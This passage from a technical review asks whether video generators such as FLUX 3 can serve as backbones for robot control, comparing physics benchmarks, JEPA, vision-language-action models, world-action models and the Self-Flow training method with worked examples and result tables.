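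Newer benchmarks measure whether the motion in a clip obeys a law. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, gave each video model a first frame showing two objects, such as two blocks of different mass at the top of identical ramps. Mass makes no difference to the acceleration here, so the blocks should reach the bottom together, and nobody needs to know the frame rate or the scale of the scene to check. If F_1 and F_2 are the two quantities that should be equal, in this case the arrival times, the score is

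S = 1 − |F_1 − F_2| / (|F_1| + |F_2|)

Arrival times of 1 second and 1.5 seconds would still score 0.8.

Six models, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Gemini Omni Flash, averaged between 0.15 and 0.42 over eight phenomena. Despite these differences, all six scored around 0.8 on VBench, a widely used test of visual quality. Scores for the same model also varied widely between phenomena. Gemini Omni Flash reached 0.85 on the sliding blocks but 0.05 on collisions, where the score is the share of scenes in which the correct block slides farther. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a score near zero suggests a more basic failure in those clips, probably in the collision itself.

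Thozhiyoor and colleagues conclude that video models "have learned to render the world without learning what holds it together". They also write that larger networks are no more consistent, but the average they report improved from 0.21 to 0.42 between the smaller and larger versions of Alibaba's Wan 2.2, and from 0.15 to 0.20 for NVIDIA's Cosmos 2.5.

In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to optics, fluids, melting and magnetism. The best of eight models, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100 over 40 tasks. Every model scored at least 93 on showing liquid settle at the same level in connected vessels. The average on free fall was 26.61, although the falling object stayed visible and continuous in every clip. The models seem to do better when a scene ends in a familiar-looking state than when the timing of the motion has to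 be right. The scoring software gave simple animations that obeyed physical laws an average of 97.5, so measurement error probably doesn't fully explain the low scores, though generated footage is harder to measure.

A robot also needs to know how outcomes change with conditions. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in video models by stating the gravity, friction or starting speed in the prompt, then using a simulator to find which value best explained the generated motion. When prompted for the Moon's gravity (1.62 m/s²), MiniMax-H3 generated objects that moved as if gravity were 11.8 m/s², stronger than Earth's. Across ten models, the correlation between requested and measured gravity lay between −0.13 and +0.16, compared with +0.77 for physically correct videos. The paper also used pairs of prompts that differed just enough to change what should happen, such as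 two book speeds of which only the faster should knock a can onto a shelf. The best model got both outcomes right in 42% of the cases that could be judged.

Neither *Principia* nor the *Last Exam* tested FLUX 3. The *Last Exam* tested a version of Cosmos 3, which scored 42, and NVIDIA makes much the same argument for Cosmos 3 as Black Forest Labs does for FLUX 3. FLUX 3 probably has at least some of these problems too.

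Supporters can answer that a model's features may contain more physics than its videos show. Esmati and colleagues took videos of possible and impossible events, ran flow matching backwards from each video to noise, and recorded the features at every layer along the way. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to tell the two kinds of event apart. With features from a small Wan model, the probe was right about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the compressed video that entered the network, it did no better than guessing, so the distinction seems to arise inside the network.

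*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) disputes the idea of hidden knowledge. At each step, a generator uses its features to estimate the finished sample, so the estimate may also contain the physics, in a form that a simple probe misses. Ghorbani studied models that generate human movement and tuned the readouts from features and estimates equally carefully. For balance and flight, the features then added almost nothing to the estimates, though early in generation one model's features contained some information that its estimate lacked. In a Wan video model, a single fixed transformation of the compressed video revealed plausibility that linear probes had missed. These results weaken the case for using such features in robot control less than they weaken the idea of hidden knowledge, because an action decoder only needs features it can use.

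The smaller Wan 2.2 model averaged only 0.21 on *Principia*, yet several robot controllers built on it complete most of their tasks. A controller apparently doesn't need a model that predicts fall times correctly to put a cube in a bowl. This supports Black Forest Labs' business plan more than its theory, since video pretraining may be useful because it teaches models how hands and objects usually move. Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on their 72,000 simulated clips reduced errors, even for types of interaction left out of the training. Part of the weakness may therefore come from the training data, which a company could change without giving up video pretraining.

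### Predicting features instead of pictures

LeCun objects to making a network predict every visual detail. In a video of a car passing a tree, nobody could predict how each leaf will move, and a driver does not need to, but a video generator still has to produce the leaves. LeCun would have a network predict an abstract description of what comes next, which can include the car and omit the leaves. He does not dispute the value of video. *A Survey* (2025), a review of simulators and world models for robots, reports his view that people develop internal models of the world through visual experience.

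His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. In V-JEPA, the version for video, one network turns the visible parts of a clip into features, and another predicts the features of the missing parts. The system could make this task trivial by giving every clip the same features, so methods of this kind need a safeguard against this collapse.

Meta pretrained V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, on more than a million hours of internet video. It then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a version of the model to predict how actions change the features it extracts from video. To control a robot arm, the system searched for actions whose predicted features came closest to those of a picture of the goal. Arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the recordings could pick up objects and put them down.

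The BeingBeyond team's *Being-H0.7* (2026) applies the idea to a controller that outputs actions directly. It argues that predicting pictures is a poor guide to action because futures that look very different can require the same movement, and a future that looks plausible can lead to the wrong one. The controller has a small set of extra tokens between its input and its actions. During training, the network runs in two versions. One receives only the present and computes the content of the extra tokens from it, while the other receives features of the real future in their place. Both learn to predict the recorded actions, and a penalty on the squared difference between their internal features makes those features more similar. Further penalties keep the features from collapsing.

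Only the version that sees the present runs on the robot, and it generates no images. The team tested it on 12 real tasks with three kinds of robot, including catching a fast-rolling ball and pouring into a moving container. It came first in all five groups of tasks, at a reported 3 to 4 milliseconds per step. These results show that a controller can do well without generating video. They are weaker evidence that feature prediction explains its performance, because the model also learned from a large collection of first-person video.

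Black Forest Labs could partly answer this objection by saying that FLUX 3 predicts in a compressed space, not in pixels, but its autoencoder must still keep the leaves if they are to appear in the finished video. Self-Flow is a better answer, because it already adopts part of LeCun's programme. Predicting real data also protects against collapse, because a network that treats every clip alike will predict the data badly.

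Supporters of generators can also point to the probe results from Esmati and colleagues. On the same tests of possible and impossible events, the smaller version of V-JEPA 2 reached 71%, ten points below the small Wan model. These tests involve judging short, simple scenes, so they do not show which features are better for moving a robot arm.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the company Robbyant take a position between the two camps. In *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, they argue that video generators designed for content creation are the wrong starting point for robots, because these generators are slow, their compressed space preserves appearance better than meaning, and ordinary video does not teach them how actions change a scene. Many also let later frames influence earlier ones, which is fine for making a clip but impossible for a robot that has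 not yet seen the later frames.

Robbyant's controller, LingBot-VA 2.0, still predicts video, but in a compressed space trained to match the features of a separate vision network. It works strictly forward in time. It infers hidden "actions" from unlabelled video by learning a short code for what changed from one moment to the next. Robbyant says the model can learn a new task from 10 to 15 demonstrations.

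This criticism applies to FLUX 3 more directly than LeCun's does, because a backbone that serves both markets has to use capacity on visual detail that only video customers need. Black Forest Labs could reply that those customers help pay for the backbone.

### Building on images and text

Physical Intelligence starts from a vision-language model because it already connects words with objects. A robot told to put the dishes in the sink has to recognise dishes, find the sink and understand that the vase should stay where it is. The web images and text used to train such models show a far greater variety of these things than any collection of robot recordings can. The company thinks the remaining step is to add robot data from many places and many kinds of robot.

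Its paper on π0.5 (2025) is the best-known test of this view. The model trained on web data, written descriptions of subtasks and recordings from several types of robot, including only about 400 hours from mobile robots doing household work. It could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. Training on more homes improved it, and with about 100 homes it came close to a comparison model that had trained in the test homes. Neither π0.5 nor its successor π*0.6, which also learns from its own attempts and from human corrections, needs to generate video.

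Some of the best evidence for this approach comes from *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper that favours video. *Fast-WAM* compared its own video-based controllers with π0.5 at folding towels on a real robot, using 60 hours of demonstrations collected for the task. The pretrained π0.5 succeeded most often and finished fastest, but without its earlier robot training it did much worse than every controller trained on video prediction. Varied robot data seems to have made the difference, though the test included no video model trained on the same data.

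Supporters of video backbones reply with a theoretical argument. VLAs have been criticized for learning physics only from robot actions, and *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the first LingBot-VA, extends that criticism to scene understanding. LingBot-VA first predicts how the scene will look next, which it can learn from any video, and then works out which movement leads from the present view to the predicted one. Only the second step needs robot recordings. The argument probably understates how much scene understanding a VLA gets from its vision-language pretraining, though that pretraining does little to teach motion.

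Vision-language models also have trouble recognising bad physics. Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested four models on clips that either obeyed or broke a physical law, and the best judged only about two-thirds of the clips correctly. Any objection to video generators based on poor physics therefore also applies to vision-language models, the rival backbone.

Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026) give the most direct reply in *iWAM*. They trained controllers on DROID, a varied collection of robot recordings from 564 scenes, and tested them in simulated environments absent from the training data. A controller that first generated a video of the future succeeded in 97% of trials, compared with 65% for a version of π0.5 that its makers had fine-tuned on DROID. The test included only three tasks, all of which involved picking up an object and moving it, so it does not show how the two would compare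 on other tasks, such as cleaning a kitchen. Tests of FLUX-mimic and FLUX 3 Action also compare them with π0.5.

The two approaches can also work together. In LingBot-VA 2.0, a vision-language model breaks a long task into steps about twice a second, and the video-based part turns each step into movements. Much of Physical Intelligence's argument about semantics would still hold for such a system, though the robots would move differently.

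### Video models with less video

Generating a video before every movement takes time. Yuan and colleagues asked whether a robot benefits from the generated video itself or from what the network learned while being trained to predict video. Their controller, Fast-WAM, combines the smaller Wan 2.2 model with a one-billion-parameter action expert and predicts video only during training. The action tokens never use the future frames, so on the robot the system can omit those frames and process the current camera image once.

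They compared this with two versions that do generate future video and one that was not trained to predict video on the robot data. They tested all of them on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, and LIBERO, a simpler one for a single arm.

| Version | Future video at run time | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-WAM | None | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Joint version | Generated together with the actions | 90.6% | 98.5% |
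| Video-first version | Generated before the actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video prediction in robot training | None | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Leaving out the generated future made almost no difference, but leaving out the practice lowered the success rate by four to eight points. With real towels, the version without practice succeeded only 10% of the time. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to produce a sequence of 32 actions, compared with 810 milliseconds for the version that generated the video first.

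The experiment shows the value of continuing to predict video while learning from robot recordings. Because all four versions started from the same pretrained video model, it does not show how much the original video pretraining contributed, which matters most for FLUX 3.

The controllers had also trained on the tasks used in these tests, and Fast-WAM did far worse when Kapoor and colleagues gave it unfamiliar ones. All the controllers in the table below use the same Wan backbone.

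| Controller | LIBERO, familiar tasks | DROID, new tasks in simulation | DROID, new tasks on a real robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Video first | 98.5% | 96.7% | 80.0% |
| iWAM | 99.0% | 93.3% | 85.0% |

On the real robot, Fast-WAM usually put one block in a bowl but never all three. It also handled objects unrelated to the instruction. The video model could still predict sensible futures in these scenes, so the knowledge was available, but the action expert could not access it from the current image alone. Twenty trials per task are too few to determine the exact percentages, but enough to establish a gap this large.

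iWAM is an attempt to get the benefit of a generated future without generating it. A single step from pure noise will not do, because an ordinary flow-matching model then outputs the average of all the possible futures. Kapoor and colleagues therefore trained the video model to cover the whole distance in one jump, from noise to video or from video to noise. During training, they use the backward jump to find the noise that corresponds to the future in a demonstration. They then take the features from a forward jump that starts at that noise, and the action expert learns to turn them into the demonstrated movements.

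If the noise had been picked at random, the features might have represented the robot grasping a cup by its handle while the recorded actions grasped it by the rim. When the controller runs on the robot, there is no recording to match, so it can use random noise and act on whichever future results. It needs only one pass through the video model. With the same number of steps for the actions, iWAM's delay was about a sixth of the video-first controller's.

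*ImageWAM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and replaces the video model with an image editor. An editor takes a picture and an instruction and changes only what the instruction requires, which is close to what a robot has to do to a scene. The main version uses an open FLUX model, the 4-billion-parameter base version of FLUX.2 klein, according to the download page for one set of weights (*ImageWAM-FLUX.2-4B-RoboTwin*).

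During training, the editor learns to predict a single image of the scene as it will look at the end of the next sequence of actions. At the same time, an action expert learns from the editor's intermediate results. On the robot, the system runs one editing step and passes its intermediate results to the action expert without finishing the image.

ImageWAM succeeded in about 93% of trials on RoboTwin and 98% on LIBERO, close to the best video-based controllers. On four real two-armed tasks, after 100 demonstrations of each, it averaged 84.5%, against 79.0% for Fast-WAM and 72.3% for π0.5. It took 263 milliseconds to produce each sequence of actions, about a quarter of the 1,081 needed when generating the video first on the same hardware, but only slightly less than Fast-WAM's 302.

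The largest difference appeared on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the conditions of the LIBERO tasks after training. ImageWAM averaged 83.1% and Fast-WAM 51.5%, which put Fast-WAM below several VLAs as well. Most of ImageWAM's lead came from visual changes. When the camera was moved, ImageWAM succeeded in 80.8% of trials and Fast-WAM in 16.4%, but when the robot itself was changed, the rates were 50.3% and 44.5%. ImageWAM's image editor may simply have been better at recognising the same scene under new conditions.

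The result is mixed for Black Forest Labs, because its technology made a good robot backbone but the model used produces only still images. The company could reply that Fast-WAM was a weak baseline, since it coped badly with new tasks in the DROID tests, and that ImageWAM should be compared with a controller that actually generates future frames. A single end picture also leaves out the timing of a movement, which matters far more for catching a cup than for hanging one up. ImageWAM also still learns to predict the future from robot recordings, one frame at a time.

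Outsiders could now run a more informative comparison by building one ImageWAM on FLUX 3 Image Klein and another on FLUX.2 klein, using the same demonstrations for both. The company says FLUX 3 Image Klein benefits from video and sound. If the version built on it did clearly better, that would be some evidence that video training helps robots even when the backbone outputs only images, although the two backbones also differ in size and in their other training data.

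### What would settle the disagreement

Black Forest Labs needs joint training to improve each medium, or at least not to harm any. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it can do harm, because understanding an image calls for abstraction and generating one calls for fine detail. They therefore kept the language and understanding parts of their editor frozen. In their tests, after training only in tidy simulated scenes, ImageWAM beat BagelVLA, a controller built on a network that both understands and generates images, 84.4% to 75.3%. In cluttered scenes it lost, 18.3% to 20.9%. The two systems differ in too many other ways for either result to be strong evidence about joint training. The comparisons in the Self-Flow experiments are more useful for that question.

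Physical Intelligence and the supporters of video disagree most about how many demonstrations a robot needs. Robbyant reports needing 10 to 15, which would be impressive if a VLA needed hundreds but not if it needed 20. A fair comparison requires training both kinds of backbone on the same robot data first. If they then did equally well after a few dozen demonstrations, a factory would have little reason to pay for the larger video model.

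The gain also has to hold at a speed that robots can use, and the published speeds are hard to compare. Fast-WAM takes 190 milliseconds to produce 32 actions, or about 6 milliseconds per action, which is not far from the figure for *Being-H0.7*. But the robot is still acting on a camera image at least 190 milliseconds old. Zhang and colleagues at Robbyant report a peak of 225 actions per second for LingBot-VA 2.0, which predicts the next stretch of video while the robot is moving and corrects the prediction when a new image arrives. A high action rate keeps the motion smooth, but it does not measure how soon the robot will detect that a part has slipped.

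## Does training on all media together help? Self-Flow and its results

Black Forest Labs has published little about how it trained FLUX 3, so the closest public evidence is the Self-Flow paper by Chefer and colleagues. The company says it used far more data and computing power for FLUX 3. The paper provides good evidence that Self-Flow trains better generators than plain flow matching does. It provides much less evidence that a network learns more from several media together than from one, and the company's argument depends on that claim.

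### Local detail and borrowed features

Plain flow matching adds the same amount of noise to every token of an example. A network can often remove that noise using only nearby tokens. For example, the patches around a noisy patch of blue sky give a good estimate of its colour, so the network doesn't need to encode that the picture shows a sky. Chefer and colleagues argue that training therefore does little to make the network learn features that describe the whole scene.

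Generators do learn some such features. In *Representation Alignment for Generation*, Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024) found that a simple classifier could recognise objects fairly well from the features of SiT, a flow-based image generator. It did much better with features from DINOv2, a network that learns to represent images but cannot generate them. They proposed a method called REPA (representation alignment). During training, a frozen copy of DINOv2 processes the clean image while the generator processes the noisy one, and an extra loss trains the generator to make its features for each patch resemble DINOv2's. With REPA, the largest SiT model needed fewer than 400,000 training steps to reach the quality that took seven million without it.

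One weakness of REPA is that a better encoder, the network that supplies the features, does not reliably make a better generator. Yu and colleagues reported that it did, but when Chefer and colleagues compared versions of DINO that varied in size and strength, the smallest produced the best images and the most capable produced the worst.

Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *What matters for Representation Alignment*. They tested 27 encoders and found that accuracy at classifying images hardly predicted how much an encoder helped (an absolute correlation of 0.26). Spatial structure, the degree to which neighbouring patches have more similar features than distant ones, predicted it well (above 0.84). An encoder with 1.88 billion parameters and 82.8% accuracy helped less than one with 80 million parameters and 53.1% accuracy. Singh and colleagues then changed fewer than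 four lines of REPA's code to transfer more of the spatial structure, which sped up training for many encoders. So the problem with large encoders may be partly fixable while still using features from a pretrained encoder.

REPA can also make images worse if it is used for too long. *REPA Works Until It Doesn't* (2025) found that switching the extra loss off after 400,000 steps gave better images than keeping it on, but switching it off after 100,000 steps gave worse ones. The two losses push the network's weights in similar directions early in training and in conflicting directions later. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) attributes this to the fixed encoder, which cannot supply the fine detail that a generator has to learn late in training.

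REPA's main weakness for a model like FLUX 3 is that it needs a suitable encoder for each medium. Chefer and colleagues found that encoders for video and sound helped little or made results worse.

### How Self-Flow works

Self-Flow replaces the outside encoder with a slowly averaged copy of the generator itself. The network in training is the student and the averaged copy is the teacher. One training step goes like this:

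1. The program draws two noise levels, t and s, from the same distribution.
2. It puts a random selection of tokens into a mask. Each token's chance of selection is 25% for images, 50% for audio and 10% for video.
3. It adds noise at level s to the masked tokens and at level t to the rest. The student receives this mixture, along with the noise level of every token.
4. The teacher receives the same example with every token at the lower of the two levels.
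5. The student predicts the velocity for every token. The squared error is the ordinary flow-matching loss, L_gen.
6. A small extra network takes the student's features from about 30% of the way through its layers and tries to predict the teacher's features from about 70% of the way through. The loss L_rep is minus the average cosine similarity between prediction and target. This similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.
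7. The program adjusts the student to reduce the combined loss, L = L_gen + γ·L_rep, with γ = 0.8. It then updates each of the teacher's weights to 99.99% of its old value plus 0.01% of the student's.

Suppose an image has ten tokens, the noise levels are t = 0.3 and s = 0.8, and the mask contains tokens 2, 5 and 9. In the student's input, those three tokens are 20% data and 80% noise, and the other seven are 70% data and 30% noise. The teacher receives all ten at 70% data. If token 5 holds the single number 2 and its noise is −1, the student receives 0.2·2 + 0.8·(−1) = −0.4 and the teacher receives 0.7·2 + 0.3·(−1) = 1.1. The student still has to output the usual velocity, −1 − 2 = −3, and also predict the features that the teacher computed from a much less noisy version of the token. The seven cleaner tokens provide most of the information available for this.

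If the average similarity is 0.9 for those seven tokens and 0.5 for the three noisy ones, the overall average is (7·0.9 + 3·0.5)/10 = 0.78, so L_rep = −0.78. If L_gen is 0.6, the combined loss is 0.6 − 0.8·0.78 = −0.024. Raising the similarity of the three noisy tokens to 0.8 would lower the loss to −0.096. The loss can be negative, and only its direction of change matters.

The program could also have drawn the levels the other way round, with t = 0.8 and s = 0.3. Then three tokens would be fairly clean, and the student would have to predict the teacher's features for seven noisy ones. Since t and s come from the same distribution, each individual token gets the same range of noise levels as in plain flow matching.

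Chefer and colleagues also tried two simpler schemes, hiding some tokens completely and giving every token its own noise level. Both made the images considerably worse. During generation all tokens have the same noise level, which rarely happens in training under either scheme. Self-Flow doesn't change the generation process, which needs only one copy of the network. The paper's evaluations used the averaged copy.

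### The size of the gains

The paper scores images by FID, the Fréchet inception distance. A fixed image-recognition network computes features for a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones, and the FID measures how far apart the two sets of features are. For a single feature, the distance would be

(m_r − m_g)² + (s_r − s_g)²

where m is the average, s is the standard deviation, and r and g stand for real and generated. If the real images average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. The full formula also covers how features vary together. Zero means that the two sets match on these statistics, so lower is better.

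FVD does the same with features from a video network, so errors in motion count too, and FAD uses features from an audio network. None of these compares a generated clip with its prompt.

Chefer and colleagues trained networks of about 625 million parameters, each on a single medium, with the same number of training steps for each method. The table also includes SRA, an earlier method that trains a student network against an averaged copy of itself but gives all the student's tokens the same noise level.

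| Task and measure | Flow matching | REPA | SRA | Self-Flow | Self-Flow compared with flow matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text to image, FID | 4.08 | 3.92 | 3.70 | 3.61 | 11.5% lower |
| Text to video, FVD | 50.95 | 49.59 | 49.75 | 47.81 | 6.2% lower |
| Text to audio, FAD | 148.9 | 148.9 | 147.2 | 145.6 | 2.2% lower |

Self-Flow's scores were lower than REPA's by 7.9% for images, 3.6% for video and 2.2% for audio (lower is better). The scores measure distances between sets of features, so a 3.6% lower FVD doesn't mean that viewers would find the videos 3.6% better.

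SRA gets about four-fifths of Self-Flow's gain over flow matching on images, but only about two-fifths on video. Mixing noise levels therefore seems to matter more for video than for images. This fits the idea that mixing discourages a network from copying one frame to the next.

The video results for REPA in the table use DINOv2, an image encoder. Two alternatives that should have suited video better did worse than no alignment. Depth Anything 3, which estimates depth, raised FVD to 51.52, and V-JEPA 2, Meta's feature predictor, raised it to 53.55. The case against REPA is weaker for audio. It tied with flow matching on the main score and was 1% to 2% better on two other versions of the measure, although Chefer and colleagues write that it degrades audio generation.

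They also trained text-to-image models at four sizes, from 290 million to one billion parameters. Self-Flow's lead over REPA grew with size, and the 625-million-parameter Self-Flow model beat the billion-parameter REPA model. Yu and colleagues found that REPA's advantage over plain training also grows with size. The two findings are compatible, since REPA can help larger models more and still fall further behind Self-Flow. But REPA apparently stayed on throughout training in the Self-Flow comparison, and it was the original version, without the changes that Singh and colleagues made. An improved REPA might close some of the gap.

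On ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, the two methods are nearly tied. Self-Flow reached an FID of 5.70 and REPA 5.89, with Self-Flow overtaking REPA after about three million training steps. DINOv2's training data included ImageNet, so this was the hardest benchmark on which to beat it. These scores are without guidance, a common technique that strengthens the prompt's influence. With guidance, *From SRA to Self-Flow* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists REPA at 1.42 and Self-Flow at 1.47.

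Each training step takes more computation with Self-Flow because the teacher also has to process the input. The backward pass that computes the weight updates usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so one more forward pass should add roughly a third. Chefer and colleagues report that text-to-image training converged about 2.8 times faster with Self-Flow than with REPA. If that figure counts steps, Self-Flow would still be about twice as fast after accounting for the extra computation. For audio, plain flow matching might recover some of the 2% difference if it trained for more steps, using the same total computation as Self-Flow.

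Some of Self-Flow's results also relied on outside encoders. For images in their mixed-media experiments, Chefer and colleagues used the FLUX.2 autoencoder, whose latent space was structured with a technique similar to REPA. Self-Flow improved results with this autoencoder and with another built directly on a pretrained encoder, where FID fell from 3.24 to 2.95, so it can be combined with methods that use outside encoders.

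### Which part does the work

Chefer and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on ImageNet. Removing the feature-prediction loss raised FID by more than four points. Keeping that loss but giving all tokens one noise level raised FID by more than one point, and allowing the second noise level to be only slightly lower than the first raised it almost as much. Using two noise levels without the feature-prediction loss improved slightly on plain flow matching. Most of the benefit comes from predicting features, and the two noise levels make that task more useful.

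Their explanation is that the student learns to infer what noisier tokens contain from cleaner ones. Jiang and colleagues dispute this. They kept the two noise levels but prevented tokens at different levels from exchanging information. On a small ImageNet model with a quarter of the tokens masked, FID after 800,000 steps was 25.06 with the block and 25.19 without it. They conclude that mixed noise works mainly as data augmentation, because it produces more varied training examples from each image.

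Jiang and Wang also developed SRA, so they have an interest in showing that Self-Flow adds less to SRA than Self-Flow's makers think. Their result also depends on the size of the mask. With half of the tokens masked, the block raised FID from 24.39 to 38.19. They attribute this to the model training on parts of images but generating whole ones. When they mixed in whole-image examples, FID recovered to 24.15, which supports their explanation for still images. They did not test video, where mixed noise seems to add the most.

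If they are right, Self-Flow's scores are still valid, but there is less reason to think that its mixed noise teaches a network how distant parts of a scene fit together. There is separate evidence that Self-Flow improves features, since a simple classifier trained on the early and middle layers recognised images better after Self-Flow than after plain flow matching. The loss is still computed patch by patch, though. *Representation by Design in Generation* (2026) adds a task to Self-Flow in which the network has to produce matching summaries of a whole image from two differently noised versions of it.

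### The robot test

For the small robotics experiment, Chefer and colleagues started from two networks trained on images, video and audio, one with Self-Flow and one with plain flow matching. They fine-tuned both on 73,500 recordings from RT-1, a collection of robot demonstrations, and tested them in SIMPLER, a robot simulator.

After 30,000 steps, the Self-Flow network was ahead in all four groups of tasks, and the other network had never managed to open a drawer and put an object inside. By 100,000 steps, the two were about equally good at picking up a can and at opening or closing a drawer, but the Self-Flow network was still clearly better at moving one object near another and at opening a drawer and putting an object inside.

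The lasting lead was measured in few trials. Chefer and colleagues tested each version twice, with ten attempts per run at moving an object near another and seven at the two-stage task. A single success therefore changes the success rates by five and seven percentage points, respectively. Both runs of each version also used the same trained weights, so they do not measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

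Chefer and colleagues describe the early lead as more efficient learning from limited robot data, but they measured training steps. Both networks had access to all 73,500 recordings, so the experiment did not test whether Self-Flow could manage with fewer, which would save a factory money. It also cannot show what video pretraining contributes, because both networks had it.

### Mixed networks and separate ones

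The same limitation applies to the experiments that seem most relevant to FLUX 3. Chefer and colleagues trained a single network of about 625 million parameters on 200 million images, 6 million videos and a million ten-second music clips. All the media shared the same parameters except in the input and output layers. The researchers compared Self-Flow with flow matching under five different weightings of the media. Self-Flow did better on all six measures under all five, lowering FID by 3% to 9%, FVD by 4% to 9% and the main audio score by 1% to 3%.

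These results show that Self-Flow works in a network trained on several media, but not that training on them together helped, because all the networks compared were trained that way. Self-Flow also improves networks that learn only one medium. It makes joint training easier because the same loss works for every medium, so developers don't have to find an encoder for each.

The paper's figures allow a rough comparison of mixed and dedicated networks for video and audio, where both used the same dataset and autoencoder and were about the same size. The mixed column below gives the best result across the five weightings.

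| Medium and method | Trained on that medium alone | Best mixed network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video, flow matching (FVD) | 50.95 | 62.7 |
| Video, Self-Flow (FVD) | 47.81 | 58.0 |
| Audio, flow matching (FAD) | 148.9 | 153.0 |
| Audio, Self-Flow (FAD) | 145.6 | 149.1 |

The dedicated networks did better each time, by 21% to 23% for video and 2% to 3% for audio. The mixed network may have done worse because it had to handle three media, but it may also have trained on fewer video clips, since only 30% of its training batches were video. The three dedicated networks also have three times as many parameters in total. The comparison gives no sign that joint training improves results in each medium at this scale, and it doesn't show how much joint training harms them.

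Each batch also contained only one medium, so the network never received a video and its soundtrack together and could not learn to infer one from the other. Any benefit could come only from shared weights, which makes this a poor test of the company's idea that the media constrain each other.

An experiment in the appendix makes a more direct comparison. A network generated video with sound better after prior training on images, video and music than after prior training on video alone. Both versions got the same number of video examples, but the mixed network had more training overall because it also trained on images and music. Its audio layers were already trained, while the video-only network's audio layers started from random values. The 200 million images could easily have helped more than the music did. A video-only start with Self-Flow also beat a mixed start with flow matching, so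 in this test the training method mattered more than the choice of media.

### Evidence from other groups

In *Does Hearing Help Seeing?*, Wu, Lian and colleagues (2025) ran the best controlled test of whether learning to generate sound improves a model's video. They fine-tuned the same pretrained video model twice on the same clips, once to generate video alone and once to generate video with sound. They then judged only the picture. An automatic score for physical plausibility was 2.1% higher with sound on a small dataset and 0.7% higher on a larger one of about 107,000 clips. On the larger dataset, the gain was 2.5% for events closely tied to their sound, such as chopping wood, and 0.2% for the rest.

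This roughly matches what Black Forest Labs' argument predicts. In one example, the video-only model showed a knife gliding above a sharpening stone, while the joint model showed it touching the stone. But the gains are small, and image quality on the larger dataset fell by 1.3%. When generating a clip, the joint model also received a written description of the sound. Wu and colleagues found that automatic captions of silent videos often described a stick hitting an object as a stick waving in the air, while the sound descriptions mentioned the impact. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better instructions.

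Generating two media in one network doesn't ensure that they match. *Beyond Co-Generation* (2026) found that more training with flow matching alone hardly improved the match between sound and picture. Aligning the network with outside encoders, including across the two media, worked much better, raising a relative measure of how often the video followed the audio from 26% to 47%. This result also suggests that outside encoders are useful for more than images.

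*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for joint training. The team ran 268 experiments with text, still images and audio, using models of up to 8.3 billion parameters, and fitted a formula for how each medium affects the others. Audio had no reliable effect on images, but images interfered with audio. By their formula, making images half of the training mix would reduce the effective amount of audio data by about a third. The media also competed for model capacity. When audio made up 10% of the mix, it had the equivalent of only 19% of the parameters, compared with 47% for images at the same share.

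The study's models predicted tokens one after another and did not use flow matching, and the audio was mostly speech unrelated to the images. The study therefore provides little evidence about sounds tied to what is on screen, such as a click that accompanies a visible impact. It provides more evidence about competition for model capacity, which carries a penalty that shrinks in the study's formula as the model grows.

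Meta's *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) used flow matching for images alongside ordinary text prediction. Training on text and on image understanding improved image generation, but training on image generation had a roughly neutral effect on the other two. Training everything together from the start also worked better than adding images later. If the same holds for robot actions, it may be better to include them from the start than to add them after pretraining, as Black Forest Labs did for FLUX 3 Action.

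The benefits of mixing are clearer for recognition and reasoning than for generation:

- *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) found that 20 billion tokens of questions about images, supplemented with general text, video or captioned images, gave better answers than 100 billion tokens of such questions alone.
- In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), adding visual data left average text scores about the same but improved answers to written questions about mazes and maps.
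- *Better Together* (2025) improved the classification of sounds by also training on images and text that had no connection to them. This makes it a little more plausible that unrelated music helped in the appendix experiment.

Training on all media together might help robots more than it helps video customers, because a robot controller needs features it can act on more than it needs beautiful frames. None of these studies tested that directly.

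### What carries over to FLUX 3

Self-Flow's advantage over plain flow matching probably carries over to FLUX 3. It appeared in every medium, and its lead over REPA grew with model size, up to the largest size that Chefer and colleagues measured. They also trained a four-billion-parameter model, whose sample images had more accurate lettering than those from flow matching. The chart in Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 announcement likewise compares only Self-Flow with flow matching, for generation and for robot tasks, and has no bar for a model trained on video alone.

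FLUX 3 generates video and sound together, so it must have learned from clips that contain both, which gives it a clear advantage over the mixed networks in the paper. If it is also much larger than those networks, its media should compete less for capacity. In the company's later training run with robot actions, video quality dipped and then recovered, which fits that expectation.

Training on sound probably has only a small effect on the picture, however. Audio makes up so few of the tokens that it contributed very little to the training loss, unless the company gave it extra weight. The results from Wu and colleagues suggest that any gain would show up mainly when objects strike or scrape each other. Those scenes matter for factory work but are a small part of what video customers make.

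Joint training could still make commercial sense even if it didn't improve results in any medium. If one network handled pictures, video and sound almost as well as three separate networks, the company would save most of the cost of training two more.

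## How good the generated video and images are

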